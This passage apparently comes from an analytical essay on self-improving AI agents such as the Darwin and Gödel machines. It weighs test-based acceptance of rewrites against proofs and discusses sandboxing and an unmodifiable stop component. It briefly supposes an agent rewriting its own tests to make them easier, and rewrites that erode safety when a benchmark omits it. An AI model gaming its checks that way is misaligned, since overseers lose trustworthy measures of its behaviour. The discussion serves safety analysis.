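The Statistical Gödel Machine made no mistakes because it accepted only three rewrites in all the runs of both versions. TRUST did better, but it still accepted only 11% to 21% of the rewrites that were real improvements. The most surprising result is that the careless rule finished only about one point behind TRUST, even though nearly half of the rewrites it accepted were no improvement. On these benchmarks, a bad rewrite lowers the score by a few points, and a later rewrite can recover them. The careless rule would be much more dangerous if a single bad rewrite could do permanent damage.

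### What a passed test can justify

The best argument for testing is that it works where proof is unavailable. It also measures the whole agent, including the language model, while a proof covers only what its axioms describe. The Darwin machine tried giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a better editing tool and counted the solved tasks, without needing a theory of why the tool would help. The gains on tasks kept out of the search show that at least some of the machine's rewrites were real improvements.

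The main argument against relying on tests is that passing a test supports trust only in situations like the test. A higher score for repairing Python code is not evidence that an agent will be careful with a user's private files. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated rewriting could make behaviour less safe with each generation. Statistical guarantees don't remove this problem, because they assume that future tasks come from the same source as the test tasks. The bounded scores discussed earlier rose while the true score fell, so a system that measures the wrong quantity perfectly can still accept a long series of rewrites that lower its true score.

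Tests are also a poor way to rule out rare disasters. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in a million tasks, we would need it to pass about three million tests in a row. The Darwin machine's SWE-bench tests cost roughly $6 per task in 2025, so testing one rewrite this thoroughly would have cost about $17 million. Prices have fallen since then, but Yudkowsky's argument for proofs concerned a billion rewrites, each of which would need an even smaller risk of failure.

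All these systems also get their standard of improvement from outside. In the Darwin and Huxley machines it comes from benchmark tasks and their tests, and in the Red Queen machine from a fixed set of verdicts. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) makes a similar observation about older machine learning methods, which change part of a system but keep some surrounding framework fixed. Keeping the standard outside the agent's control is a sensible precaution, since an agent that could rewrite its own tests could make them easier. But as a result, the experiments show agents getting better at meeting a standard that people chose, and give little evidence about whether an agent could choose a good standard for itself.

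Zhang and colleagues ran all their agents in sandboxes with strict time limits. They also suggest that future systems could have a part that can stop the rest and that no rewrite can change. A sandbox limits the harm a bad agent can do during testing, but an agent that behaves well inside one may meet situations outside it that the tests didn't cover.
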